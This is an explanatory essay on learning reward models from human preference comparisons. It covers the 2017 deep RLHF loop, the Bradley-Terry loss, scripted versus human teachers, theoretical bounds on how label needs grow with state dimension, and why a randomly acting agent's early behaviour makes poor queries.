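# High-dimensional state spaces and random early behaviour as obstacles to learning reward models from human feedback

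## How does an agent learn a reward model from human feedback?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. In the classical setting, a programmer writes the function that computes the reward, but for many goals nobody knows how to write that function well. A backflip, for example, is easy to recognise but hard to specify in code. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that researchers spent two hours writing a reward function to make a simulated hopping robot do a backflip. The resulting backflip was less elegant than the one the robot learned from a person comparing video clips for under an hour.

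The alternative is to learn the reward. People judge pieces of the agent's behaviour, a program fits a neural network, called the reward model, to their judgements, and the agent maximises the model's output. When people compare two pieces of behaviour, the method is usually called preference-based reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two research groups that introduced it independently in 2011. The main resource it requires is people's time, and the amount a task needs depends heavily on what the agent's states look like and how the agent behaves when people start judging it.

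### A walking robot without a reward

For example, a two-legged robot might learn to walk in a physics simulator. At each time step the simulator supplies a state, a list of numbers such as joint angles and limb speeds. The agent responds with an action, here a list of motor torques, and the simulator computes the next state. A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability distribution over actions. In current work the policy is a neural network whose weights start out random. A reward function $r(s,a)$ gives a number for each state $s$ and action $a$; for the walker it might be forward speed plus a bonus for staying upright. The return is the sum of these rewards over a run, usually with later rewards discounted a little, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

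Without a reward function, the simulator still runs, but nothing in it distinguishes walking from twitching on the floor. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, noticed that the common rule of ending an episode when the robot falls reveals part of the task. They replaced it with a penalty that the agent had to learn about, which left the human teacher as the only source of information about the goal.

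### The loop

That paper introduced the deep-learning version of the method, and most later work uses the same loop. For the walker, the loop works as follows.

1. The current policy drives the robot for a while, and the program stores the states and actions.
2. The program cuts two segments out of the stored behaviour and shows them to the teacher as short films, one or two seconds long in the 2017 experiments.
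3. The teacher picks the better segment, or declares a tie, or answers that the two cannot be compared, in which case the program throws the query away. The 2017 instructions for the walker told people to prefer the clip in which the joint where the limbs meet moves further to the right, and to break ties by its height.
4. The program refits the reward model to all the labels collected so far.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the reward model's output, as if that output were the true reward. The loop then returns to the first step with a changed policy, whose segments look different from the last batch.

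In the 2017 version these processes ran in parallel, so the agent never waited for a person. Refitting the reward model keeps changing the reward, so Christiano and colleagues chose learning algorithms that tolerate this and train only on fresh experience. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which describes an algorithm that has since become a common baseline, instead recomputes the reward of every stored step after each refit, so the agent can keep learning from old experience. In both cases the segments come from the agent itself, so a teacher can compare only what the agent has already done.

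### From answers to rewards

The step from a choice between two films to a number for every state and action needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $\hat r$ for the reward model and $\hat R_1$, $\hat R_2$ for its summed output over the segments $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$. The probability that the teacher prefers the first is then

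$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)=\frac{\exp \hat R_1}{\exp \hat R_1+\exp \hat R_2}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R_1-\hat R_2)}},\qquad \hat R_i=\sum_t \hat r(s^i_t,a^i_t).$$

Elo ratings in chess work the same way: a difference in points translates into a probability of winning. Fitting the reward model means choosing its weights to make the recorded answers probable, which amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss

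$$L=-\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)}\Big[\mu_1\log P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)+\mu_2\log P(\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1)\Big].$$

The pair $(\mu_1,\mu_2)$ is the label: $(1,0)$ if the teacher chose the first segment, $(0,1)$ for the second, and $(0.5,0.5)$ for a tie.

Suppose the walker staggers forward in one clip and topples over in the other. A half-trained reward model gives the stagger a total of 0.4 and the fall a total of 1.2. The difference is −0.8, so the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the stagger is $1/(1+e^{0.8})$, about 0.31. The teacher does prefer the stagger, so the loss on this query is $-\ln 0.31$, about 1.17. Its slope with respect to the difference in totals is $P-\mu_1=0.31-1=-0.69$, so a step of gradient descent raises the total for the stagger and lowers the total for the fall. If the totals are 1.5 and 0.3 after some updates, the predicted probability is 0.77,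 the loss is 0.26, and the slope is only −0.23, so answers that the model already predicts hardly change it.

Each label compares only the summed rewards of two segments. In the 2017 robot tasks, a segment held between 15 and 60 time steps, and a single label doesn't show which steps made the difference. The model can learn that only from many labels on overlapping behaviour. Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the difference between two equally long segments unchanged, so the labels cannot determine the zero point, and implementations normalise the output. Each comparison also provides little information. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, put it at one bit and propose that people rate individual segments on a scale instead, partly because a comparison cannot express that both segments are bad.

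People also make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious, but under the formula the chance of error approaches zero as the difference in reward grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a teacher answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability becomes $0.9P+0.05$, which never falls below 0.05, so a single mistaken answer adds at most about 3 to the loss.

The sum in the formula also assumes that people weigh every moment of a clip equally and judge each moment without regard to what came before. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) questioned both assumptions and built a reward model that takes in the history of the segment and learns how much weight to give each moment. They trained agents from stored data, using preference labels they provided themselves. On four maze tasks, agents scored an average of 20 with the standard reward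 model, 49 with theirs and 59 with the true reward. On simulated locomotion the gap between the two models was smaller, with 62 for the standard model and 84 for theirs. The standard method therefore needs many labels partly because it describes human judgment poorly, and not only because of high dimensionality or poor exploration.

### Steps are cheap and labels are dear

The loop uses environment steps, each one tick of the simulator, and labels, which take a person's attention. For the backflip, OpenAI reported using about 900 labels, which took less than an hour of human time, and about 70 hours of robot experience, simulated much faster than real time. Christiano and colleagues reported in their conference abstract that people gave feedback on about 0.1% of the agent's interactions; a later version of the paper has the more cautious "less than 1%".

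In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, an Atari run took about a day on a rented machine and cost roughly $25 in computing, while 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. The two costs were comparable, and Christiano and colleagues concluded that further savings on labels were already bringing diminishing returns. But the $25 paid for some 50 million time steps, so a label cost around fourteen thousand times as much as a step. The minimum wage is also the wrong price for labels that take skill to give. Kim and colleagues labelled their control tasks themselves because they expected crowd workers' answers to be noisy. Steps are more expensive on a physical robot, but nearly all the controlled evidence comes from simulators, where it makes sense to count labels and to use extra steps freely if that reduces the number of labels needed.

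### Scripted teachers

Most published results use a scripted teacher, a small program that answers the queries in place of a person. The experimenter takes a task that already has a reward function and hides the function from the agent. The program adds up the true reward over each segment and prefers the segment with the larger total. *PrefCLM* (2024), which proposes having language models give the labels, notes that most existing work relies on scripted teachers.

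The main reason is the number of labels the experiments need. In *PEBBLE*, each learning curve averages ten runs, and the new algorithm used up to 1,400 labels per run on the locomotion tasks. One curve on one task can therefore require 14,000 labels, which would take a person 12 to 19 hours at the three to five seconds per query that contractors needed in 2017. Comparing several methods on several tasks multiplies that total. A hidden reward also lets the experimenter measure how much true reward the trained agent collects, which is impossible when the goal exists only in somebody's head.

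Algorithms look better when they are tested with a teacher who never errs, so Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) added faults one at a time in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based methods. One scripted teacher flips 10% of its answers, and another draws its answers at random from the Bradley-Terry formula. Others give more weight to the end of a segment, declare ties when the segments' total rewards are close, or skip a query when neither segment contains enough of the desired behaviour. The two algorithms they tested coped well with ties and skipped queries, which even helped on a four-legged robot, but wrong answers often made both perform much worse.

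In the 2017 experiments, human labels on the robot tasks ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient. The exception was a four-legged robot called Ant, where human labels did better because people were instructed to favour standing upright. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as 40% fewer scripted ones. Kim and colleagues warned that scripted evaluation can mislead, having found that people and scripted teachers often disagreed on the same pairs. For instance, a person notices which way a robot in a maze is heading, but the scripted total doesn't include it. Scripted labels can also understate how well a method works with people. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports that one baseline did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones.

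More recently, *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported a smaller gap between the two kinds of teacher. Across seven datasets, the same method scored an average of 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. Most of the loss came from one walking dataset, where the score fell from 108 to 91. But the clips came from stored data, some of it from expert behaviour, so people never had to judge the random movements of an untrained robot.

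Tests in which people label behaviour while the agent learns are still small. For *LEMUR* (2026), a method that learns from teachers with conflicting preferences, the researchers acted as the teachers and gave 200 labels each in under half an hour. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) used five volunteers and 400 queries on a window-opening task on which the *PEBBLE* algorithm performed poorly. The screen showed the volunteers each segment's total reward as a "soft reference", so their judgments were not fully independent of a scripted teacher's. Learning curves from scripted teachers are good evidence of which of two methods needs fewer labels under the same rules, but they probably underestimate how many labels a person would have to give.

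### The experiments of 2017

Earlier preference-based work dealt with small discrete problems, or continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, and assumed the reward was linear in hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues moved to simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and to Atari games, where the reward model took in four stacked images of 84 by 84 pixels. They trained agents on eight robot tasks with 700 human labels each and, for comparison, with 350, 700 or 1,400 scripted labels. With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 scripted labels they slightly outperformed them, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit earlier for behaviour that usually leads to success. The seven Atari games used 5,500 human labels each. Every result with human labels comes from a single run.

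According to the paper's appendix, 25% of all comparisons on the robot tasks involved segments from a randomly initialised policy network. With a budget of 700 labels, that meant collecting 175 before the agent had learned anything. On Atari it was 500 comparisons, about 9% of the budget. The researchers wanted a usable reward model before training began, because an untrained one might push the policy into bad behaviour that later training would not correct. They then reduced the labelling rate as training went on. None of the paper's ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time, varied the size of this first batch, so the paper does not show whether 175 such labels were too many or too few.

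In one ablation, the researchers collected all queries at the beginning of training, and the agent performed poorly. It moved on to states that the early labels did not cover. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and maximising that part led to odd behaviour. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

Selecting queries by ensemble disagreement had mixed results. The program trained three reward models on different samples of the labels, generated ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. The researchers called their version crude, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

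The failures were on Atari games. With scripted labels, the agents never matched ordinary training on Breakout or Space Invaders, though they improved a good deal on both. On Qbert, with human labels, the agent did not learn to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to understand. DeepMind's post on the same work, *Learning through human feedback*, describes the failures more bluntly than the paper does, saying that on games like Qbert and Breakout the system "failed to work at all". On the driving game Enduro, however, the agent trained on human labels did better than the one trained the ordinary way. Random exploration rarely overtakes another car, so the ordinary agent learned little, whereas people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

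These figures are out of date, because algorithms that reuse old experience have largely replaced those of 2017. In 2021, Lee and colleagues taught the same hopping robot to do a backflip with 50 queries, although in both backflip experiments the researchers gave the feedback themselves and had no true reward to measure the result against. The loop and the formula are still used, and the generic algorithm that Kaufmann and colleagues describe still begins by filling its store of experience with randomly generated behaviour.

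The number of labels needed to learn a reward can grow steeply with the number of state dimensions. An untrained agent acts at random, so a teacher who compares clips of its early actions can convey little about how it should behave.

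## Why does the number of labels needed grow with the number of dimensions?

A reward model has to predict the reward of every state and action from labels on a small sample of them. Each extra dimension enlarges the space of possible states and leaves a typical state further from the labelled ones. If the reward is smooth but has no other structure, the number of labels needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but if it is a weighted sum of known features, the number of labels grows only in proportion to the number of features. The seriousness of the obstacle therefore depends on which of these cases a real task resembles.

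### Counting cells

The mathematician Richard Bellman called this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods for inferring people's goals from their choices, Rawat and Rust (2026) connect the phrase with replacing continuous quantities by a grid. If a program cuts each of $d$ state variables into ten intervals, the grid has $10^d$ cells. That makes 100 cells for two variables, 1,000 for three and 10 billion for ten.

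If the reward could take an unrelated value in every cell, a learner would need at least one label involving each cell. The locomotion runs in *PEBBLE* used up to 1,400 labels, which is enough for the 1,000 cells of a three-dimensional grid but not for the 10,000 cells of a four-dimensional one.

This count makes the method look slightly worse than it is, because each query shows two segments of many states. With segments of 60 steps, 1,400 queries show 168,000 states. In principle, those could cover all 100,000 cells of a five-dimensional grid, though consecutive steps mostly fall into the same cell or an adjacent one. But the teacher still gives only 1,400 answers, each a choice between the total rewards of two segments. That is too few binary answers to determine even the signs of 100,000 unrelated rewards.

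In practice, a neural network estimates the rewards of unlabelled states by giving similar rewards to similar states, so nobody fits a separate value for every cell. This works well if most states have a labelled state nearby, but in high dimensions most do not.

### Distances become nearly equal

Take two random states whose $d$ coordinates are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Their squared distance is a sum of $d$ squared differences, each with mean $1/6$ and variance $7/180$. The sum has mean $d/6$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{7d/180}$, so its spread relative to its mean is

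$$\frac{\sqrt{7d/180}}{d/6}\approx\frac{1.18}{\sqrt d}.$$

The average distance between two random points in a unit cube grows faster with dimension than the spread does, because the coordinates' random deviations partly cancel. For large $d$, the distance is about $\sqrt{d/6}$, with a standard deviation of about 0.24 regardless of $d$. In two dimensions, the average distance is 0.52, and the nearest of 1,400 random points is typically 0.013 away, less than 3% of the average. In 100 dimensions, the average is about 4.1 and the nearest of 1,400 points is about 3.3 away, so the nearest labelled state is hardly more relevant than one picked at random.

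Widening the neighbourhood doesn't help much. A box that contains 1% of the unit cube's volume has sides of length 0.1 in two dimensions, 0.63 in ten and 0.76 in seventeen. An average over the nearest 1% of states in seventeen dimensions therefore covers about three quarters of the range of every variable.

The calculation is a worst case because it assumes independent coordinates. The joints of a walking robot move together, and many combinations of angles and speeds never occur, so the states the robot visits may have close neighbours even when its state vector is long.

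### The rate for deep reward models

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, proved how fast a neural reward model improves with more labels. In their setting, a teacher compares two actions in the same state, a network learns from $N$ such comparisons, and the policy takes the action with the highest predicted reward. They measure the result by its regret, the true reward the policy loses on average by not taking the best action:

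$$\mathcal E(\hat r)=\mathbb E_s\big[r^*(s,\pi^*(s))-r^*(s,\hat\pi(s))\big].$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward, $\pi^*$ picks the best action, and $\hat\pi$ picks the action that the learned model $\hat r$ rates highest. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most of order

$$N^{-\frac{\beta}{(d+2\beta)(3-2\alpha)}}.$$

The input dimension $d$ is the number of values that describe the state and action. The parameter $\beta$ measures how smooth the true reward is. With $\beta=1$, the reward can have kinks but its slope cannot exceed a fixed limit, and with $\beta=2$, the slope can also change only at a limited rate.

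The margin $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how clear the teacher's preferences are. Luo and colleagues assume that, for any $t$ below one half, the states where the teacher prefers the best action to an alternative with probability at most $1/2+t$ make up at most a share $c\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$ of all states, where $c$ is a constant. When $t=0.1$, these are the states where the teacher chooses the best action at most 60% of the time. Their share is at most $0.1c$ with $\alpha=0.5$ and at most $0.0001c$ with $\alpha=0.8$, and it approaches zero as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

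The dimension enters the exponent through a trade-off in the network's depth, $M$. A deeper network can fit the true reward more closely, which reduces the approximation error as $M^{-2\beta/d}$. But it can also fit chance patterns in the sample, and the error from this overfitting grows as $M/\sqrt N$. The two errors are equal when $M=N^{d/(2d+4\beta)}$, where each is $N^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)}$. With $\beta=1$, halving the approximation error takes a network twice as deep in two dimensions and 32 times as deep in ten, and the deeper network needs more labels to limit overfitting. Luo and colleagues show that $N^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)}$ bounds the reward model's squared error, and that the regret is at most of the order of this squared error raised to the power $1/(3-2\alpha)$.

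To halve the regret bound, the number of labels must grow by a factor of $2^{(d+2\beta)(3-2\alpha)/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$ and $\alpha$ near 1, this is $2^{d+2}$, which is 16 in two dimensions, 4,096 in ten and 524,288 in seventeen. The half-cheetah, a simulated running robot that many papers use as a test, has a 17-dimensional state. Adding its six motor torques brings the input to 23 dimensions and the factor to about 34 million. The factor also grows when preferences are less clear, which corresponds to a lower $\alpha$. In ten dimensions, it rises from 4,096 to about 17 million when $\alpha$ falls to 0.5.

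These factors describe how the bound falls once $N$ is very large. At realistic numbers of labels, the bound is too large to be informative. For $d=10$, $\beta=1$ and 1,400 labels, $N^{-1/12}$ is 0.55, but the full theorem multiplies this by $d^2(\log N)^2$, which is more than 5,000, before any constants. The theorem also covers only finite sets of actions and comparisons of single actions, whereas a robot's torques are continuous and its teacher compares segments. It also requires that no action be nearly absent from the comparisons, which may not hold when an agent chooses its own behaviour.

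Luo and colleagues also ran simulations with 16,384 training comparisons and two actions. Regret rose as they made more of the labels ambiguous, which fits the margin theory. A wide range of network sizes performed about equally well. But all the main experiments used ten-dimensional states, so they don't test the effect of $d$. Their reward was also a sine wave of a single weighted sum of transformed coordinates, which is much simpler than the worst case in the theorem.

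### Is the exponential growth real?

An upper bound gives a number of labels that is enough even for the hardest reward in a class. Fewer may also be enough, and there are signs that this bound is loose.

Without a margin condition ($\alpha=0$), the theorem gives a weaker guarantee than a direct argument does whenever the mean squared error is below 1. In any state, the greedy policy loses at most the model's error on the best action plus the model's error on the action the policy takes. Averaged over states, the loss is therefore at most a constant times the mean squared error to the power 1/2. The theorem has the power 1/3 instead.

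*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) also derives a faster rate, for reward models whose input is a known $d$-dimensional embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a text. With $n$ comparisons, its bound on the error in the predicted preference probabilities is of order $n^{-(1+a)\beta/((1+a)\beta+d)}$, again leaving out logarithms. Here the constant $a$ describes the regularity of the probabilities, not the margin. In ten dimensions with $\beta=1$, halving this bound takes 2,048 times as many labels if $a=0$ and 64 times as many if $a=1$. These figures are only roughly comparable with the figure of 4,096 because the error measures differ, though both measures behave like a squared error when preferences are clear.

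*Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Low-Rank Matrix Estimation* (2020) cites the classical result that learning a function of state and action to accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{d+2}$ samples when the only assumption is a limit on the function's slope. That result is for numerical observations, but learning from comparisons is no easier, because under the Bradley-Terry model one answer carries no more information about a difference in reward than a direct reading of that difference with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2. Halving the plain error of a reward model therefore takes at least $2^{d+2}$ times the labels for the hardest such rewards, and halving the squared error takes $2^{(d+2)/2}$ times, or 64 times in ten dimensions. Sun and colleagues' rate with $a=1$ has the same exponent.

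The number of labels needed can grow exponentially with $d$ even when the best action always leads by a fixed gap. An agent might still act well on a poor estimate, since it only has to identify the best action, and with such a gap the greedy policy makes no mistakes once the model's largest error is below half the gap. But suppose the state space contains many small regions, separated by strips that the agent never visits, and in each region one of two actions is clearly better, independently of the other regions. A smooth reward can fit this description, the number of such regions grows exponentially with $d$, and a learner has to guess in every region without a label. So assuming only that the reward is smooth does not rule out exponential growth, even if the true exponent differs from the one in Luo and colleagues' theorem.

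Which comparisons are most useful also depends on the goal. Luo and colleagues want good choices, so they prefer pairs with a clear winner, because unclear answers lead to wrong choices. For accurate rewards, Sun and colleagues recommend pairs that are fairly close in reward, because little can be learned about the size of a difference from nearly certain answers. When two rewards differ by 5, the slope of the logistic function is about 0.007, compared with 0.25 when they are equal, so changing the difference hardly changes the answers.

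### Rewards with a simple form

A smooth reward takes many labels to learn because each label constrains the reward only for nearby states and actions. If the reward has a known global form, a label in one place constrains it everywhere. The simplest case is a linear reward $r(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ is a known list of $d$ features and $\theta$ holds $d$ unknown weights.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed this case. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the weights that best fit $N$ comparisons satisfy

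$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma}\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Doubling the number of features therefore about doubles the labels needed for a given accuracy. If we ignore constants, an error of 0.1 takes $100d$ labels, which is 1,000 for ten features and 1,700 for seventeen. The number of labels is of the same order when the teacher compares whole trajectories, with each feature summed over time. The table shows how many times more labels each case needs to halve its error bound. For the smooth rewards, it uses Luo and colleagues' regret bound with $\alpha$ near 1.

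| Dimensions | Smooth reward, $\beta=1$ | Smooth reward, $\beta=2$ | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 4,096 | 128 | 4 |
| 17 | 524,288 | 1,448 | 4 |

The subscript $\Sigma$ in the linear result is a matrix built from the feature differences between the compared actions. It scales the error in each direction by how much the data vary there. If no query showed two actions that differ in torso height, for example, the weight on torso height could be completely wrong without adding to the error. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which the greedy policy loses at least 0.1 in expected reward at every sample size above one, because an action that the data hardly cover can get a high estimate by luck and the greedy policy then chooses it. A pessimistic policy, which lowers its estimates for poorly covered actions, achieves the $\sqrt{d/N}$ rate if the data cover the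 good actions well enough. A simple reward therefore keeps the number of labels manageable only if the queries cover the relevant differences between actions.

Ranking a fixed set of items has a similar structure. To rank 1,000 arbitrary items, a person must supply about 8,500 bits of information, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible orders. Each comparison gives at most one bit, so the ranking takes at least 8,500 comparisons. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) studied the case where the items have known positions in $d$ dimensions and the person ranks them by distance from an unknown ideal point. They compare this to the way an optician finds the right lens among millions with a handful of "better or worse?" questions.

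Each answer places the ideal point on one side of a plane halfway between two items. Together these planes cut the space into regions, one for each possible ranking. For $n$ items in $d$ dimensions, the number of regions grows as $n^{2d}$, so the minimum number of comparisons is of order $2d\log_2 n$. For 1,000 items, this is about 200 in ten dimensions and about 340 in seventeen. Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm comes within a constant factor of this minimum on average by skipping every question whose answer follows from earlier ones. If the questions are chosen at random, however, a 50% chance of finding the exact ranking of 1,000 items in ten dimensions requires comparing at least 93% of the 499,500 pairs.

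Their main result assumes that the person never contradicts the ranking and that the positions are known in advance. A version that tolerates errors needs on the order of $d\log^2 n$ comparisons for an approximately correct ranking. A robot's reward model also has to score states that nobody has ranked, and an approximate ranking is usually good enough for it. The 93% therefore overstates how badly random queries do in practice.

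Sun and colleagues point out that reward-model datasets for language models typically have too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for each response. Scoring $n$ items separately takes at least on the order of $n\log n$ comparisons. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, exceeds this with 1.7 million comparisons between 130 language models. A typical reward-model dataset compares each response only once, so it has half as many comparisons as responses. The network can learn from so few only because it predicts the reward from features that different responses share.

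In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (May 2026), Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao study rewards between the linear and the merely smooth case. They assume that both the reward and the environment's transitions follow a known kernel, a function that measures how similar two state-action pairs are. In each episode the agent runs two policies from the same starting state and receives one label. They prove that this one bit per episode is enough for the average regret per episode to fall towards zero as the number of episodes $K$ grows.

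The rate depends on $2\nu/d$, where $\nu$ is the smoothness of the kernel. In a linear model the agent has to explore $d$ directions. A kernel model has infinitely many directions of diminishing importance, and their importance diminishes more slowly as $d$ grows. For $\nu=2.5$, a common choice, the bound on average regret shrinks roughly as $K^{-0.20}$ in two dimensions and $K^{-0.033}$ in ten. Halving the bound takes about 33 times as many episodes in two dimensions and about a billion times as many in ten. This is again an upper bound, and Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could improve on it. Part of the bound also comes from learning how the environment behaves, which requires no human judgement.

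### Which dimension counts?

The 2017 Atari agents received four stacked images containing 28,224 pixel values in total. Even under the linear rule of $100d$, a reward model on raw pixels would need about 2.8 million labels, but the agents used 5,500. So the length of the input cannot determine how many labels such a task needs.

At least three numbers could serve as $d$. The first is the input dimension, which is the length of the vector that the reward model receives. The second is the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be much smaller. If a fixed camera films a robot arm with six joints, the images have thousands of pixels, but the six joint angles determine every pixel. The third is the number of quantities that the reward depends on, which can be smaller still. A simulated walker's state has 17 values, but a reward for moving forward while upright depends on little more than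 speed and posture. If each of these two quantities is divided into ten intervals, the grid has 100 cells, and 1,400 labels would provide an average of 14 per cell.

*Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem that uses these distinctions. It assumes that the states and actions lie on a low-dimensional curved surface inside the input space, and that the reward is a smooth function of $d_r$ features, which are smooth functions of the state and action. Under these assumptions, the squared error of the reward model falls as $N^{-\beta/(\beta+d_r)}$, up to logarithmic factors. With $\beta=1$ and two features, halving the squared error takes eight times as many labels, however many dimensions the input has.

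This conclusion is too strong because the assumption allows any smooth feature, including the reward itself. Every smooth reward would then count as having one feature and need few labels to learn, which contradicts the classical lower bound. The low rate is believable only if the features are known in advance or are much easier to learn than the reward. If they are unknown, the learner has to find them, and doing that from labels takes many labels. Unlabelled experience is easier to collect, so it makes sense to learn a compact representation from it first.

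Low-dimensional data reduces the number of labels needed more readily than a reward that depends on only a few quantities. A network trained on images from a six-jointed arm has to generalise only over images that the arm can produce, so a smooth reward is in effect a function of six variables. Nobody has to identify the six joint angles for this to hold, provided that the surface on which the images lie does not bend too sharply. Finding the two or three quantities that the reward depends on is harder, because the unlabelled images do not show which ones people care about. Even in the linear model, where a single direction in feature space determines the reward, the number of labels needed grows with the number of features, $d$, because the direction is unknown.

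Other theorems replace the number of input dimensions with a measure of how varied the possible reward functions are. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) uses the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest series of inputs in which each one can still add information about the reward that the earlier ones didn't provide. The eluder dimension can be small even when the input has many dimensions, but only if the designer has already restricted the model to a simple class of reward functions.

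So the best candidate for $d$ is the number of directions in which the reward could vary over the data, given what the learner already knows. The input dimension is an upper limit on that number. It is far too high for images, but may be only a few times too high for a robot's joint angles and speeds.

### Labels to learn the reward, steps to learn to act

An agent with a perfect reward model would still have to learn how to walk, and this also gets harder with more dimensions. Rawat and Rust describe a worst-case lower bound on the number of arithmetic operations needed to solve a decision problem with a known reward, $d_s$ continuous state variables and $d_c$ continuous action variables. For accuracy $\varepsilon$, the bound grows as $(1/\varepsilon)^{2d_s+d_c}$.

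The classical bound in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Low-Rank Matrix Estimation* likewise applies to learning the long-term value of each action from experience. Under this bound, halving the error for the half-cheetah, which has 17 state variables and six torques, would take 34 million times the experience. Yet agents with access to the true reward routinely learn to make this robot run. Practical tasks evidently have much more structure than the worst case, so there is good reason to doubt that the worst-case bounds for labels describe practical reward learning.

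Li and colleagues' bound on the error in estimating a policy's value has one term that shrinks as the number of recorded transitions grows and another that shrinks as the number of labels grows. If the reward is smoother and depends on fewer quantities than the environment's dynamics, far fewer labels than transitions are enough. The 2017 Atari runs similarly used thousands of steps for every label. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) also derives separate bounds for the number of interactions with the environment and the number of queries.

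If an agent trained on preferences learns slowly on a large robot, the cause may be a poor reward model or the difficulty of controlling the robot. Comparing it with an agent trained on the true reward helps separate these causes. If both agents learn slowly, more labels are unlikely to help much.

### Do published feedback budgets grow with dimension?

The number of labels needed seems to grow much more slowly than the input dimension. In a rough comparison from the 2017 experiments, the half-cheetah had 17 state variables and a budget of 700 human labels, while the Atari games had 28,224 pixel values and a budget of 5,500. The input was more than a thousand times as long, but the budget was only about eight times as large. This rules out exponential growth in the length of the input, and even proportional growth looks unlikely.

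The comparison shows little beyond that, because the Atari and robot experiments also differed in almost every other way. The Atari reward model used a network designed for images, which has a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. The games had different goals from the robot tasks, and the agents learned with a different algorithm. Even with the larger budget, the method failed on Breakout and Qbert.

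Researchers also choose label budgets before an experiment. All eight robot tasks in 2017 had the same budget, although the robots differed in size. Researchers tend to pick a number of labels that they can feasibly collect and that shows a difference between the methods they want to compare, so it needn't be close to the smallest number that would work. The algorithm can also affect the number of labels more than the task does. Between 2017 and 2021, the number used to teach the hopping robot its backflip fell 18-fold, although the robot didn't change.

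A fair test would keep the robot, the true reward and the teacher fixed and change only the input to the reward model. Adding variables irrelevant to the task would raise only the input dimension. Adding joints that move would also raise the dimension of the data, and a reward that depends on those joints would raise the number of dimensions that matter to the reward as well. The policy would receive the same inputs in every version, so that learning to act gets no harder, and the experimenter would measure how many labels each version needs to reach the same score. Comparing robots of different sizes cannot replace this test, because a robot with more joints is also less likely to do anything useful when it moves at random, and the teacher has less basis for choosing between its first segments.

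## Why do queries from a randomly acting agent teach so little?

The first segments a teacher sees from an untrained agent show twitching, stumbling and falling, and rarely include the states that matter for the task. They also look alike, so teachers guess or skip the query. The reward model fitted to these early labels trains the next policy, whose behaviour supplies the next queries, so the problem can persist in later rounds.

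### Which states do random actions reach?

An agent starts at the closed end of a corridor, with its goal 20 cells away. It steps forwards or backwards with equal probability, except at the wall, where it can only step forwards. From a cell $k$ cells from the wall, it takes $2k+1$ steps on average to get one cell further, so it takes $1+3+\dots+39=400$ steps on average to reach the goal.

A second task has 20 stages instead of a corridor. Each stage offers two moves, and the wrong one sends the agent back to the beginning. Each extra stage roughly doubles the average time a random agent needs to finish, so 20 stages take an average of $2^{21}-2$ steps, or about 2.1 million. The shortest route through either task is 20 correct moves, and the difference in average time comes entirely from how far a wrong move sets the agent back. A walking robot is closer to the staged task, because one bad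 step can end in a fall, though usually more than one movement would have kept it upright.

Suppose a program draws its first queries from 10,000 random steps. In the corridor, the agent reaches the goal about 25 times if it restarts after each arrival. In the staged task, the chance of even one success is about 0.5%, so the queries will almost certainly include no successful segment. A teacher can still favour partial progress, which gives comparisons an advantage over a reward that arrives only at the end. The longest correct run in 10,000 steps is typically 12 or 13 stages, and a person who can see the difference will prefer it to a run of three. But the labels can't cover the last few stages until the agent reaches them.

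Extra motors make this worse. Suppose each motor can turn in two directions, and a move counts as correct only if every motor turns the right way. An agent acting randomly then needs an average of 62 steps to complete five stages with one motor, and about 1.1 billion with six, as on the half-cheetah. Real robots tolerate more error than this, but coordinated movement does become rarer as the number of joints grows.

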